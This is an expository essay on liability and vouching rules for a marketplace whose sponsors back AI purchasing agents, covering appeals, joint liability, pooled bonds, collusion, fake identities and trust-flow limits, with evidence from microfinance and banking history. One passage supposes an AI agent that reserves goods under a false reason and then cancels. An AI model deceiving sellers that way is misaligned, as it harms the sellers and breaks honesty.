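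The marketplace can get most of the benefit of speed by suspending the agent and freezing the bond at once, and taking the money only after an appeal. For an agent that saves its deployer $50,000 a year, a mistaken two-week suspension costs about $1,900, far less than a mistaken $40,000 sanction. Appeals can also make sanctions much more accurate. Suppose d is 0.5 and f is 0.3. If appeals overturn two-thirds of the false sanctions and a tenth of the correct ones, d falls to 0.45 and f to 0.1. Avoiding a violation then saves a sponsor $14,000 on average instead of $8,000, and a blameless sponsor loses $4,000 on average instead of $12,000.

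Guilty sponsors will appeal too. If an appeal requires a $1,000 deposit that the sponsor loses only if the appeal fails, appealing a $40,000 sanction pays whenever the chance of success is above about 2.4%. A $10,000 deposit raises that threshold to 20%, but a small firm that did nothing wrong may not have $10,000 to spare while its bond is frozen.

Some violations can be proved without a hearing. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (Cochinescu, 2026) describes a supply-chain system that slashes automatically only when signed statements are enough to show who is at fault, as when one company gives two incompatible origins for the same goods. If two companies contradict each other, the system preserves their statements as evidence for an outside judge. The marketplace could adopt the same division, slashing automatically if the purchasing agent signed two incompatible statements about one order. But an agent that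 reserves boxes, gives everyone the same false reason and then cancels never contradicts itself, so a judge would have to decide its case.

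## Free-riding when several parties are liable

More than one party may have to pay for the same violation. The logistics firm might have an outside sponsor, or many firms might back their agents with one shared fund. Each party then bears only part of the cost of its own carelessness.

Experiments with borrowers show two ways joint liability can go wrong. A borrower may take more risk because her partners will cover the loss. Partners may also leave the checking to one another, so that nobody does it.

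### Taking risks at a partner's expense

Fischer (2010; final version 2013), in *Contract Structure, Risk Sharing, and Investment Choice*, tested risk-taking among 256 female clients of a microfinance lender in Chennai, India. The women played a game in pairs. In each round, a player borrowed 40 rupees and chose one of eight investments. The safest always paid 80 rupees, and the riskiest paid either 280 rupees or nothing, with equal probability. Riskier investments earned more on average. A player who couldn't repay sat out the rest of the game, and under joint liability so did her partner.

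Fischer also varied what partners could see and do. In some games, a divider hid each player's investment from her partner, although the two could still talk. In others, each player could veto her partner's investment, and a veto left the partner with the safest one.

The free-riders were mostly the 30% or so of players who had taken large risks in a preliminary game. Fischer measured risk by the expected profit on the investments players chose. When the divider hid their choices, joint liability raised this group's average from 51.3 to 64.7 rupees. They did not pay their partners for the added risk, since successful players handed over no more after an investment that could have ended in default than after one that couldn't. The extra risk-taking disappeared when partners could see each other's choices.

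Partners' vetoes reduced risk-taking more than Fischer's lender would have wanted. When a divider separated the partners, vetoes cut risk-taking by bold players by 22%, and players as a whole took about 6% less risk than when they borrowed alone and bore all their own losses. Partners blocked profitable investments because they shared the losses but had no right to the profits. When Fischer made each pair split all income equally, players took more risk and nobody defaulted.

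*Microfinance Games* (Giné, Jakiela and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar experiment with 493 owners and employees of small businesses in a market in Lima, Peru. Each loan was 100 points. A safe project always paid 200 points, and a risky one paid 600 or nothing, with equal probability. Under joint liability, a player whose project succeeded had to repay the loan of a partner whose project failed. The table shows the games in which default ended a player's borrowing.

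| Rule | Risky choices | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Each player liable alone | 34% | 82% |
| Joint liability with an anonymous partner | 49% | 94% |
| Partner's choice also revealed after each round | 47% | 95% |
| Partners also sit together and talk | 58% | 91% |
| Players also choose their partners | 53% | 94% |

Joint liability led players to take more risks, yet the lender recovered more of its money because partners paid for each other's failures. A marketplace would not benefit in the same way. A partner's repayment covers the bank's loss, but a hospital that needed boxes last week still lacks them after a second sponsor pays half the sanction. The increase in risk-taking is therefore more relevant to a marketplace than the increase in repayment.

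Much of the extra risk came from cautious players, because the safe project was no safer for them when their partner gambled. A player who chooses the safe project normally keeps 100 points after repaying her loan, but if her partner gambles and loses, she repays both loans and keeps nothing. With a gambling partner, she therefore has a 50% chance of keeping nothing whichever project she chooses. Otherwise, she keeps 100 points if she chose the safe project and 400 or 500 if she gambled. The most cautious players were about five percentage points more likely to choose the risky project when their partner was less cautious. Talking increased this effect, probably because players learned their partners' plans in time to copy them.

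Letting players choose their partners helped somewhat. Pairs of two very cautious players made up 5.6% of pairs when players could choose, and 3.6% in the other joint-liability games. Players made risky choices 53% of the time when they chose their partners, compared with 58% when partners were assigned but could talk. However, choosing partners made no overall difference when defaulters could go on borrowing. Players also favoured relatives and friends, so if a marketplace let firms choose their own co-sponsors, the firms would probably sort themselves somewhat by caution and a good deal by whom they already knew.

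Some economists welcome the extra risk. VoxDev's *By allowing risk sharing, joint-liability lending can foster entrepreneurship among microcredit borrowers* reports that in the Mongolian trial, people were less reluctant to borrow for riskier projects when liability was joint. This is good if the project is a bakery that might fail, but much less so if an agent might harm sellers who never agreed to bear the risk.

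### Leaving the checking to others

Suppose supervising the purchasing agent costs $500 a year and saves $1,200 in expected sanctions, as in the earlier example. A sole sponsor would pay for supervision. If two sponsors split the sanction equally, supervision saves each of them $600, so either would still pay for it. If three split it, supervision saves each only $400, so none of them pays for it, although it would leave the group $700 better off.

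A sponsor that pays a share s of the sanction supervises only if

s × $1,200 > $500,

which means that its share must be above about 42%.

Even two equal sponsors may fail to supervise, because one check is enough and each would prefer the other to pay for it. If a sponsor thinks the other will check with probability p, its own check saves it (1 − p) × $600 on average. This equals the $500 cost of checking when p is one-sixth. If the sponsors can't coordinate and each checks one-sixth of the time, the chance that nobody checks is 5/6 × 5/6, or about 69%. They can avoid this by agreeing in advance who will check.

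### Ways to divide the sanction

A marketplace can restore sponsors' incentive to supervise by changing how much each one pays. The table applies several payment rules to a case with three sponsors and the full $40,000 sanction.

| Rule | Yearly saving from supervision | Who would pay $500 for it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | $400 each | Nobody |
| Full sanction for each sponsor | $1,200 each | Any of them |
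| Half for a lead sponsor, a quarter for each of the others | $600 for the lead, $300 for each of the others | The lead |
| 70%, 25% and 5%, according to control | $840, $300 and $60 | The sponsor with most control |

Charging every sponsor the full $40,000 gives each one a strong reason to make sure somebody supervises the agent. But a violation can then cost the three sponsors $120,000 in total. Even if supervision keeps the chance of a violation at 4%, they expect to lose a combined $2,400 a year. So they would refuse to back an agent whose access is worth $2,000, even though it does sellers an average of only $800 of harm a year. A false accusation also costs three sponsors money instead of one.

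Courts often use a milder rule, joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole loss from any one of the parties at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rich defendant who is 1% at fault but may have to pay $99,000 of a $100,000 loss. The rule protects victims when the main culprit has no money, but it doesn't solve the supervision problem. If the marketplace collects $40,000 once, and each of three sponsors is equally likely to pay it, supervision still saves each of them only $400 on average. If the marketplace always pursues the richest sponsor, that sponsor has all the incentive to supervise, even if it has no control over the agent.

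Naming a lead sponsor settles who should do the checking. *Asymmetric group loan contracts* (Carli, Suetens and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea with students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Pairs of students played borrowers who decided, over twenty rounds, whether to pay to monitor each other. With equal loan terms, a borrower did best by making the same choice as her partner. With unequal terms, one borrower did better by monitoring regardless of her partner's choice. The average monitoring rate was 16% with equal terms and 67% with unequal terms, and borrowers earned only slightly less under the unequal terms.

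The result supports giving one party a clear reason to check, but in a marketplace the others might not check too. In the Tilburg game, monitoring by one borrower made it worthwhile for the other to monitor. When three sponsors back one agent, however, a check by the lead sponsor makes further checks less useful. The other sponsors may also not report problems they notice if they have nothing at stake, which is a reason to make each of them bear a quarter of the sanction.

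A lead sponsor that supervises the agent and bears the whole sanction expects to spend $500 on supervision and $800 on sanctions each year, so it would ask the other sponsors for at least $1,300 a year unless it benefits from the agent too. The sponsors also have an incentive to nominate whichever of them has the least money to lose. The marketplace can prevent this by requiring the lead to post its share as a bond.

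Dividing the sanction according to control puts most of it on whoever can prevent a violation most easily, but control is hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that responsibility for an AI system is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and that outsiders can find it hard to trace harm to a particular design choice. Sponsors can also manipulate the measure. If a freight broker pays 25% of the sanction because it can read the agent's logs, and would pay 5% if it couldn't, it saves $160 a year by giving up that access.

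Dividing the sanction by fault after the harm has a different drawback. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in accidents involving AI, and 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI system itself. When the researchers explained that a system can't legally be at fault, jurors often shifted that blame to the victim or the person using the system, instead of leaving it all with the company that ran the system. They did so in 27% to 73% of the cases where they had blamed the system, depending on how the researchers counted. A marketplace jury might likewise blame the seller for trusting an agent. It would be safer to fix each sponsor's share at admission, using easily checked facts such as who can change the agent's spending limit and who can shut it down.

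### A deployer with an outside sponsor

When a freight broker backs the logistics firm's agent, the simplest rule is for the firm to pay first and the broker to pay only what the firm can't. Under this rule, a firm that can pay the full $40,000 has as much reason to supervise the agent as it would without a backer.

If the firm has only $10,000, supervision saves it $300 a year and saves the broker $900. The firm won't spend $500 on supervision, but the broker will if its contract lets it read the logs and suspend the agent. The broker could also pay the firm to supervise the agent, or refuse to back the agent until the firm agrees to. The broker's money therefore makes up for the firm's weak incentive only if the broker also gets some control.

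Fischer's experiment suggests that a broker with a veto would use it too often. Suppose the firm could earn an extra $3,000 a year by letting the agent place rush orders, which would raise the chance of a violation by five percentage points. The expected sanction would rise by $1,000, of which the broker would bear $750. The broker would forbid rush orders unless the firm paid it at least $750, even though allowing them would make the two parties $2,000 better off in total. Giving the broker a share of the agent's profits would make it more willing to agree, but also less like Bond and Rai's careful cosigner, who gains nothing from the loan.

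### Bonds pooled by many firms

A pooled bond is a shared fund that many firms pay into, and the operator deducts the sanction from it when any firm's agent commits a violation. This may appeal to small firms because none has to post $40,000 alone. But if 100 firms contribute equally, a firm that pays for supervision that saves the fund $1,200 gets only $12 of the saving.

Careful firms in the pool also pay for the failures of careless ones. In the earlier mix, half the agents have a 2% chance of a violation and half have a 20% chance, so each firm must contribute $2,200 a year if contributions are equal. A careful firm's own expected sanction is only $400, and it will leave the pool if its access is worth $2,000. Once all the careful firms have left, the contribution rises to $4,000.

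In lending, too, careful borrowers pay for others and may leave. In the Lima games, the heaviest costs fell on the most cautious players, who were most likely to have money when a partner failed. In the Philippines, centres that dropped group liability kept more borrowers. The most dramatic departures were from funds that American states set up in the early 20th century to protect bank depositors. *Deposit Insurance* (Thies and Gerlowski, 1989) describes how Texas banks at first praised their fund, then left it as contributions rose. Participation fell from 896 banks to 34 between 1924 and 1926, and failures among those that remained helped to end the fund.

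Thies and Gerlowski, who oppose deposit insurance, try to separate the effect of the funds from that of the farm and business slump in the 1920s, which would have hurt these banks anyway. They compare states with and without funds, allowing for year, region and urbanisation. They estimate that a fund raised the yearly failure rate of state banks by 0.7 percentage points, but the result is only weakly significant. Banks leaving the funds are stronger evidence than bank failures, because a bank that could avoid a rising contribution by leaving had an obvious reason to do so.

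Some earlier pools did better. *An Antebellum Lesson* (Clement 2010) describes how Indiana made 13 banks liable for one another's debts from 1834 to 1857. A director from each bank sat on a board that could close a member, restrict its lending or limit its dividends. None of the banks failed. New York instead had a fund to which banks made limited contributions, and it left supervision to three commissioners who could not own bank shares. In 1841, four bank failures led to claims of more than $1.7 million against the fund, which held $572,000.

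Weber, whose research Clement summarises, argues in *Bank Liability Insurance Schemes Before 1865* (2011) that member banks restrained one another when they had both a reason and the power to do so. Ohio had a board like Indiana's, but four Ohio banks failed. Weber attributes the difference to Indiana's banks having more of their own money at stake. Ohio's banks guaranteed only one another's notes, and the state also had a fund to reimburse banks that paid for a failure, according to the FDIC (2024), the US deposit insurer. Thies and Gerlowski point out that these state banks were effectively monopolies, so the fear of losing protected profits may also have kept them careful.

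A hundred firms in an online marketplace are more like the banks in New York or Texas than those in Indiana, because they don't know one another's agents and can't restrict them. Giving them the power to suspend one another's agents would create another problem, since many would be competitors.

The marketplace could keep the pool and still make supervision worthwhile by having each firm pay the first part of its own sanction. If a firm pays the first $20,000 and the pool pays the rest, supervision saves the firm $600, more than its $500 cost. *A little skin in the game* (2018) examines a similar change to joint-liability loans through an experimental game with Tanzanian sunflower farmers. Its model predicts that requiring collateral from each borrower would attract people with strong social ties but put off risk-averse people with weak ones. A large first payment should likewise keep some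 cautious newcomers out of the marketplace.

### When the operator relies on sponsors

The operator can free-ride too. Once sponsors are liable, it may check agents less closely. Lenders seem to reduce their effort in this way, since Green Bank's officers spent less time collecting repayments in new centres with group liability. When New York's legislature debated its bank fund, Representative Hubbell warned that the fund would weaken the public scrutiny that restrained banks.

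A marketplace that cuts its own checks also weakens its sponsors' incentive to supervise. If the chance of detection falls from 50% to 20%, supervision saves the logistics firm an average of 0.06 × 0.2 × $40,000 = $480 a year, which is less than the $500 it costs. The firm therefore stops supervising, and the chance of a violation rises from 4% to 10%.

The operator might not notice that violations have increased. 100 such agents used to commit an average of four violations a year, and the operator detected half of them. They now commit ten, and it detects a fifth. In both cases it records two violations and collects $80,000 in sanctions, but the harm to sellers is now two and a half times as large. An operator that keeps this money has even less reason to look further, because its income is unchanged and its costs have fallen.

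The marketplace can measure its detection rate by running test agents that break the rules and counting how many it catches. The test orders should go to sellers who have agreed to take part, so that nobody loses a real sale.

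## Collusion and fake identities

A sponsor may do worse than neglect its checks and sell its vouch to a deployer it knows is dishonest. Several parties may form a ring and vouch for one another, whatever their agents do. A single party may also vouch for itself under a second name.

### When collusion pays

A sponsor profits on average from selling a vouch if the price exceeds the expected sanction, q × d × S. In the marketplace example, the expected sanction is $20,000 if the agent is certain to commit one violation, so the sponsor won't sell for less. The deployer won't pay that much unless it expects to gain more than $20,000 by cheating. A sale therefore doesn't weaken deterrence by itself, because the sponsor and deployer together still face an expected sanction of $20,000.

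The danger comes from sponsors that can't lose the full sanction. A freight broker that is about to close and has $5,000 left expects to lose at most $2,500. It would sell a vouch for $3,000, which makes a fraud worth $15,000 profitable. An exposure cap can have the same effect. If a broker with a $40,000 cap sells ten vouches for $6,000 each, it collects $60,000 and can't lose more than $40,000, even if the marketplace catches all ten agents. The marketplace can prevent this by counting the full sanction for every open vouch against the cap.

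A sponsor that sells vouches repeatedly benefits if each penalty takes only part of its bond. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies companies that sell answers from one AI model but can secretly use a cheaper one. Each time a company is caught, it loses a fraction of its remaining stake, so the penalty shrinks while the saving from cheating stays the same.

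The same would happen to a broker with a $40,000 bond if the marketplace took half of what remained after each detected violation. Suppose the broker sells one vouch a month for $10,000, always to a cheat. The first sale costs it 0.5 × 0.5 × $40,000 = $10,000 on average, so it breaks even. The second costs $7,500, the third $5,625 and the fourth about $4,200. After four sales it has earned $40,000 and lost about $27,300 on average. Shang and colleagues find that taking the whole stake at the first detection removes the problem, while expelling companies whose stake falls below a minimum barely reduces it. The marketplace could also make the broker refill its bond before it vouches again.

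A ring gains nothing if every member posts a real bond. If two firms vouch for each other and both cheat, each expects to lose $20,000 because of the other's agent. A ring profits when the sanction falls on something its members can replace cheaply, such as an account's standing. Suppose a new account costs $50, and the marketplace expels both the offender and its sponsor when it detects a violation. The ring can replace both accounts for $100, so a violation costs it $50 on average instead of $20,000. The ring needs an outsider to admit its first member, but it can then admit the rest itself. Each new identity is profitable if it costs less than its access is worth.

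A firm also gains little by vouching for itself under a second name if the marketplace already holds the full bond. The second name helps the firm when the marketplace is relying on an independent opinion of the agent, or on a second company to pay if the first can't. If the logistics firm's outside sponsor is a shell company that the firm registered for $500, the marketplace has no independent opinion and no second company that can pay.

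Extra names can also protect money from a sanction. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2025) considers blockchain services that participants secure by pledging a cryptocurrency, ETH. Someone who holds 200 ETH but needs only 100 to attack a service can put the other 100 under another name so that the sanction doesn't apply to it.

One remedy is to deduct surplus stake from the attacker's penalty, so that the attacker saves nothing by hiding it. If an attack needs 100 ETH and the attacker commits 150, the penalty is 150 − 50 = 100. But if the attacker splits the 150 between two accounts and attacks with both, the rule deducts the 50 twice, and the total penalty falls to 50. Taking the same percentage from every attacking account removes the gain from splitting, but may not stop an attacker from keeping some stake out of the attack. Chitra and colleagues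 prove that no slashing rule can prevent both splitting and hiding stake. A marketplace has an easier problem, because an agent needs no minimum stake to cheat. The marketplace can require a separate $40,000 bond for every agent, including any extra identities a deployer creates.

### When borrowers coordinate against the lender

Lending theorists have asked what a lender can achieve when borrowers know things it doesn't and can agree on what to tell it. *Moral Hazard, Collusion and Group Lending* (Laffont and Rey, 2003) models two borrowers who can see how hard each other works and a lender that can't. The borrowers have no savings, so the lender can reward them for success but can't fine them for failure.

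Suppose hard work raises a borrower's chance of success from 50% to 90%, but she dislikes it as much as losing $10. To make hard work worthwhile for her, a lender that deals with her alone must let her keep $25 after a success, because a 40-point increase in her chance of getting $25 is worth $10 on average. She then receives $22.50 on average, which leaves her $12.50 ahead after subtracting $10 for her effort.

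The lender can do better by asking each borrower about the other:

1. If she reports that her partner worked, the partner gets $10, which just covers the effort.
2. If she reports that her partner didn't work, the partner gets nothing. She gets 70 cents, but must pay back $1 if the partner's project succeeds.
3. Accusing a lazy partner earns her 20 cents on average, and accusing a hard-working one costs her 20 cents, so she tells the truth.
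4. Her partner expects this and works.

The lender now pays only the cost of the effort. But the two borrowers can defeat the scheme by agreeing not to work and to report that both did, so that each collects $10 without making the effort.

If borrowers can make such agreements, the lender's best contract ignores their reports and rewards them only when both projects succeed.

| Borrowers' situation | Best contract | Average payment above the cost of effort |
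|---|---|---|
| They can't see each other's work | $25 for each borrower who succeeds | $12.50 |
| They see it and don't collude | $10 if the partner confirms the work | $0 |
| They see it and collude | $17.86 each if both succeed | $4.46 |

The last contract works because the pair can lie about effort but can't fake two successful projects. Laffont and Rey conclude that a lender gains when borrowers watch each other and loses some of that gain when they collude. This still holds if the borrowers see each other's work imperfectly, or if watching is slightly burdensome. If watching is too burdensome, the lender has to return to individual contracts.

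Borrowers can also collude when the lender asks how risky their projects are. *Collusion and group lending with adverse selection* (Laffont, 2003) assumes that safe borrowers tend to have safe partners, perhaps because they share the same soil or local market. The bank asks each borrower whether her own project is safe and uses the answer to set her partner's repayment. A borrower might owe $80 if her partner says "safe" and $60 if her partner says "risky". Her own answer doesn't change what she owes, so she has no reason to lie. But two safe borrowers who talk beforehand can both say "risky" and save $20 each.

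When borrowers share what they know and can compensate each other, a contract based only on what they tell the bank does no better than individual loans. The bank has to use something it can observe, such as whether the partner's project succeeded. Group lending is then the best of the simple contracts. However, *Group lending with adverse selection* (Laffont and N'Guessan, 2000) finds that the ordinary group contract also fails when partners can pay each other, and that the lender needs a version designed to withstand collusion.

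Rai and Sjöström (2004), in *Is Grameen Lending Efficient?*, are more hopeful about borrowers' reports on one another. Poor villagers can't write and enforce every side agreement they want. Where such agreements are limited, a lender gains by asking borrowers about one another after a default, which it can do at public repayment meetings. It can then avoid punishing a whole group for one member's bad luck.

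Sponsors and deployers are usually companies with lawyers and bank accounts, so they are likely to be better at making side agreements than villagers. Suppose a marketplace offers a freight broker a reward for reporting a violation by the logistics firm. The firm expects to lose $20,000 if the broker stays silent and $40,000 if the broker reports the violation with proof, so it would pay up to $20,000 for silence. A reward below that amount won't persuade the broker to report. A reward above $40,000 would be a mistake, because the two could stage a violation, report it and share the profit.

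### Telephone companies that vouch for their customers

American telephone companies vouch for callers who pay them. Under STIR/SHAKEN, a system the large companies had to adopt by mid-2021, the company that puts a call on the network attaches a signed grade to it. A grade of A means the company knows the customer and knows that the customer has the right to use the number shown. A grade of B means it knows only who the customer is, and a grade of C means it knows neither.

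The caller chooses and pays the phone company, while the person who answers has no say. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The number shown belonged to someone who had nothing to do with the calls, yet Lingo Telecom had graded the calls A. That August, Lingo agreed to pay $1 million to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator.

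Even a fine of that size may not deter a small company. If it earns a tenth of a cent on each of 100 million illegal calls, it makes $100,000, while a 5% chance of a $1 million fine costs it only $50,000 on average.

The FCC can also impose a harsher sanction by removing a company from its database of companies with plans for preventing illegal calls. Other companies may not accept calls directly from a company that is missing from the database. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies for deficient filings. Those are much easier to prove than a dishonest grade, so the removals are poor evidence that the FCC can catch companies that sell good grades. Removal also hurts a company with many honest customers far more than one that carries little except illegal calls and can start again under a new name.

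### Borrowers under other names

Lenders call a borrower who exists only on paper a "ghost borrower". A real borrower can also default and then apply again as someone else. This was possible in rural Malawi, where few people had reliable identity documents. In *Credit Market Consequences of Improved Personal Identification*, Giné, Goldberg and Yang (2012) fingerprinted a random subset of farmers applying for loans there. Fingerprinting greatly improved repayment among the farmers most likely to default, but not among the others. The threat of losing future loans evidently meant little to the riskiest borrowers until the lender could recognise them.

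An identity check does not help when a real person borrows on someone else's behalf. Goetz and Sen Gupta (1996), in *Who Takes the Credit?*, found that women in rural Bangladesh kept full or significant control of only about 37% of the loans they took out. Male relatives often used the money, while the women remained liable. In the marketplace, a firm with a good record could similarly register an agent that another firm runs. The marketplace would be more likely to notice if it asked who pays for the agent's model and who receives the goods it buys.

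### Measured manipulation in agent registries

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains. Anyone can register an agent, and almost anyone can rate one. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 to 13 May. They found more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3% to 15% of those on each chain had a valid registration file that listed a service.

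To look for fake reviewers, they traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account. They flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source as possible members of a coordinated campaign.

| Blockchain | Reviewers | Share flagged | Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | Median cost of one rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 15.8% | 5.5 cents |
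| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 59.2% | 77.9% | 0.42 cents |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 86.8% | 0.27 cents |

A company might set up accounts for real customers, so a common source of money doesn't prove fraud. That explanation is less likely for the largest groups, whose reviewers moved from agent to agent giving the same scores with the same labels. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times. The purpose isn't always to raise an agent's score. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

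The scores are easy to move because most agents have few ratings. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of perfect scores it needs to reach an average of 90 out of 100 is

n × (90 − m) / (100 − 90), rounded up.

An agent with two ratings that average 86 needs one more perfect rating to raise its average to 90. If it had twenty ratings with the same average, it would need eight more perfect ones, which cost about two cents on Base. On all three blockchains, one perfect rating is enough to bring the median agent to 90.

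The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but the rule applies only to the owner's account, so an owner can open another account and rate the agent from there. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid or used the agent. The sums at stake are still small. The median agent on Base had received about 70 cents in payments, though that is 259 times the cost of a rating. Xiong and colleagues did not study whether anyone lost money by trusting a false score.

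Someone who rates an agent risks nothing, unlike someone who vouches for it. But if a marketplace let highly rated agents vouch for others, rings of colluding agents could exploit it cheaply, because the ratings they put at stake might have cost only a few cents to obtain. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry accept ratings only from real transactions, make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, and limit the combined influence of accounts that share a funder.

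### Trust with a limited capacity

Another defence limits what fake accounts can gain when some get in. In *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, Levien and Aiken (1998) proposed measuring trust as a flow through a network, like water through pipes. Levien then used the idea to run Advogato, a website for free-software developers that opened in 1999. Members certified one another, and the software calculated whom to accept.

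The calculation starts from a few accounts that the operator trusts. *A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004) gives the capacities Advogato used: 800 units of trust for the starting point, 200 for accounts one or two steps away, 50 for those three steps away, and less beyond that. An accepted account uses up one unit and can pass on the rest. If a fraudster persuades a member with a capacity of 50 to certify a fake account, at most 49 units can flow through that member, so at most 49 of the fraudster's accounts can get in by this route, however many the fraudster creates.

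Levien (2004), in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, acknowledges that the method can limit how many hostile accounts enter but can't keep out any particular one. The site had more than 1,000 active members and very little spam, which he treats as anecdotal evidence that the method worked.

Advogato's members were easy to fool, and they risked only embarrassment by certifying a fake account. Someone posing as the well-known programmer Richard Stallman registered under his initials, "rms", and 288 members certified the account at the highest level. One of them was fairly sure it was fake but certified it anyway as a tribute to Stallman.

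Ruderman also found a flaw in the mathematical guarantee. An account's capacity depends on its distance from the starting point, and a fraudster can shorten that distance by getting one well-placed member to certify the wrong account. In his example, the fraudster misleads one member with a capacity of 400 and 400 members with a capacity of 1. The guarantee seems to allow 399 fake accounts. But once the well-placed member is linked to the other 400, their capacities rise to 25 each, and as many as 9,999 fakes can enter. He adds, in a discussion below his post *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, that the attack works even if honest members certify only the fraudster's own accounts. An operator therefore has to set each account's capacity so that new certifications can't raise it.

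Requiring several vouches for each newcomer protects less than it seems to. Duniter is software for digital currencies whose members admit one another by certification. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) derives the largest number of fake members that a group of attackers can create. If a newcomer needs three certifications and each member can give six, attackers with 10 certifications to give can create at most 10 fake members one step away, 50 within two steps and 210 within three. The number grows because each fake member needs only three certifications to join and can then give six.

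*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits payments between AI agents by giving each link between two agents a capacity in money. A payment goes through only if the links between buyer and seller have enough capacity left, and it occupies that capacity until it settles. If the buyer is satisfied, the capacity becomes free again and the buyer's direct link to the seller grows by the amount paid. If the buyer complains, the capacity is permanently lost.

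Suppose two honest firms each have a $10,000 link to an account that a fraudster controls. The fraudster owns four accounts and joins them with links of $1 million each. Any payment from an honest firm to any of the four has to cross one of the two $10,000 links, so honest firms can never have more than $20,000 at risk at once. If they have already paid $6,000 to one of the accounts, only $14,000 is left for the other three. The fraudster can't raise the $20,000 limit by adding accounts or enlarging the links among them. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit.

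The limit depends on some accounts being honest from the start, because all trust flows from them. It also lets the fraudster take the $20,000. A new seller can get its initial trust by paying a non-refundable fee of the same amount, so fake sellers can't get it for free. They can earn more trust by behaving well. A seller that properly fulfils ten $5,000 orders from one buyer gains $50,000 of that buyer's trust, and may then take a $50,000 payment and disappear.

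Dishonest buyers can also destroy trust between honest agents by complaining about good service. Zhang and colleagues limit this damage by letting buyers build trust only by paying honest sellers, and by restricting how many links a payment can cross. If the maximum is four links, a buyer can destroy at most three dollars of trust for every dollar paid to honest sellers.

These protections can also disadvantage honest newcomers. *Anduin* (2026) proposes a reputation score for agent marketplaces, capped at what the buyer has already settled with sellers it knows. Fake accounts can't raise that cap, but a buyer with no history gets no useful scores, and one with a short history may find many sellers tied at the maximum.

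Capacity limits do not stop an established member from selling a link to a fraudster. In AgentValve, the member loses only some capacity when the fraud is discovered. A marketplace could make the sale unprofitable by requiring the member to post a bond for each link and forfeit it if the marketplace detects fraud. If a link allows $10,000 of open orders and the marketplace detects half of all frauds, a $20,000 bond makes the member's expected loss $10,000. The member won't sell the link for less than that, and a fraudster who can take at most $10,000 has no reason to pay more.

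## How far up a chain of vouching the sanction should reach

A chain of vouching lets a marketplace admit firms it doesn't know. Suppose a wholesaler with a long record in the marketplace vouches for a freight broker. The broker vouches for a logistics firm, which vouches for its AI purchasing agent. If the agent commits a violation, the firm bears the sanction, and the marketplace has to decide whether to penalize the broker and the wholesaler too.

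If the sponsors above the deploying firm are also penalised, they can cover the sanction when the firm can't pay, and they will choose more carefully whom to vouch for. But each sponsor further up the chain knows less about the agent and has less influence over it.

### A sanction that shrinks at each step

The marketplace could charge every sponsor, but charge each one a fraction α of what the sponsor below it loses. The nth sponsor then loses S × αⁿ⁻¹, and however long the chain is, the total never exceeds

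S / (1 − α).

With S = $40,000 and α = 0.5, that limit is $80,000. The table adds a bank that vouched for the wholesaler. The last column shows each sponsor's average saving if supervision cuts the yearly chance of a violation from 10% to 4%, as before.

| Sponsor | Loss after a detected violation | Yearly saving from supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics firm | $40,000 | $1,200 |
| Freight broker | $20,000 | $600 |
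| Wholesaler | $10,000 | $300 |
| Bank | $5,000 | $150 |

If checking costs $500 a year, it is worthwhile for the firm and the broker but not for the wholesaler or the bank. The $150 figure overstates the bank's incentive, because the bank can't restrict the agent directly. It has to persuade the wholesaler to press the broker to press the firm. If each of these three requests succeeds 80% of the time, the agent is restricted only about half the time, and checking is worth about $77 to the bank.

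A larger α would make the bank more attentive. At α = 0.9, it would lose $29,160 after a violation, so supervision would save it $875 a year. But the four sponsors would then lose $137,560 between them. Even with a 4% chance of a violation, their combined expected loss would be about $2,750 a year, more than the $2,000 that access is worth. At α = 0.5, their expected loss would be $1,500 a year, and they could afford to back the agent.

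### Losses that multiply down the chain

So far each sponsor has vouched for one other firm. In practice the wholesaler might vouch for ten, each of which vouches for ten more. Suppose every member runs one agent with a 1% chance of a violation each year.

| Steps below the wholesaler | Agents | Wholesaler's loss per detected violation | Wholesaler's expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own agent | 1 | $40,000 | $200 |
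| One | 10 | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Two | 100 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Three | 1,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Four | 10,000 | $2,500 | $125,000 |

If each member vouches for k others, each new level adds k × α times as much expected loss as the level before, here 10 × 0.5 = 5 times. The wholesaler expects to lose $156,200 a year, 80% of it because of firms four steps away that it has probably never heard of, while a member at the bottom expects to lose $200. The marketplace's oldest and best-known members would therefore be the first to stop vouching.

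Losses stop growing from level to level only if k × α is at most 1. But the broker, like co-sponsors who split a sanction, has reason to check the firm only if α is above about 0.42. Both conditions can hold if each member vouches for at most two others. If each vouches for three or more, any α high enough to give the broker reason to check also makes the wholesaler's losses grow at every level.

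Large losses give the wholesaler a reason to examine how the broker chooses its own partners. The broker and everyone below it cost the wholesaler $15,600 a year on average. A yearly review of the broker's admission checks would save the wholesaler $1,560 if it prevented a tenth of the violations in that branch. Inspecting one agent four steps away could save at most $12.50.

### Caps, limits and expiry dates

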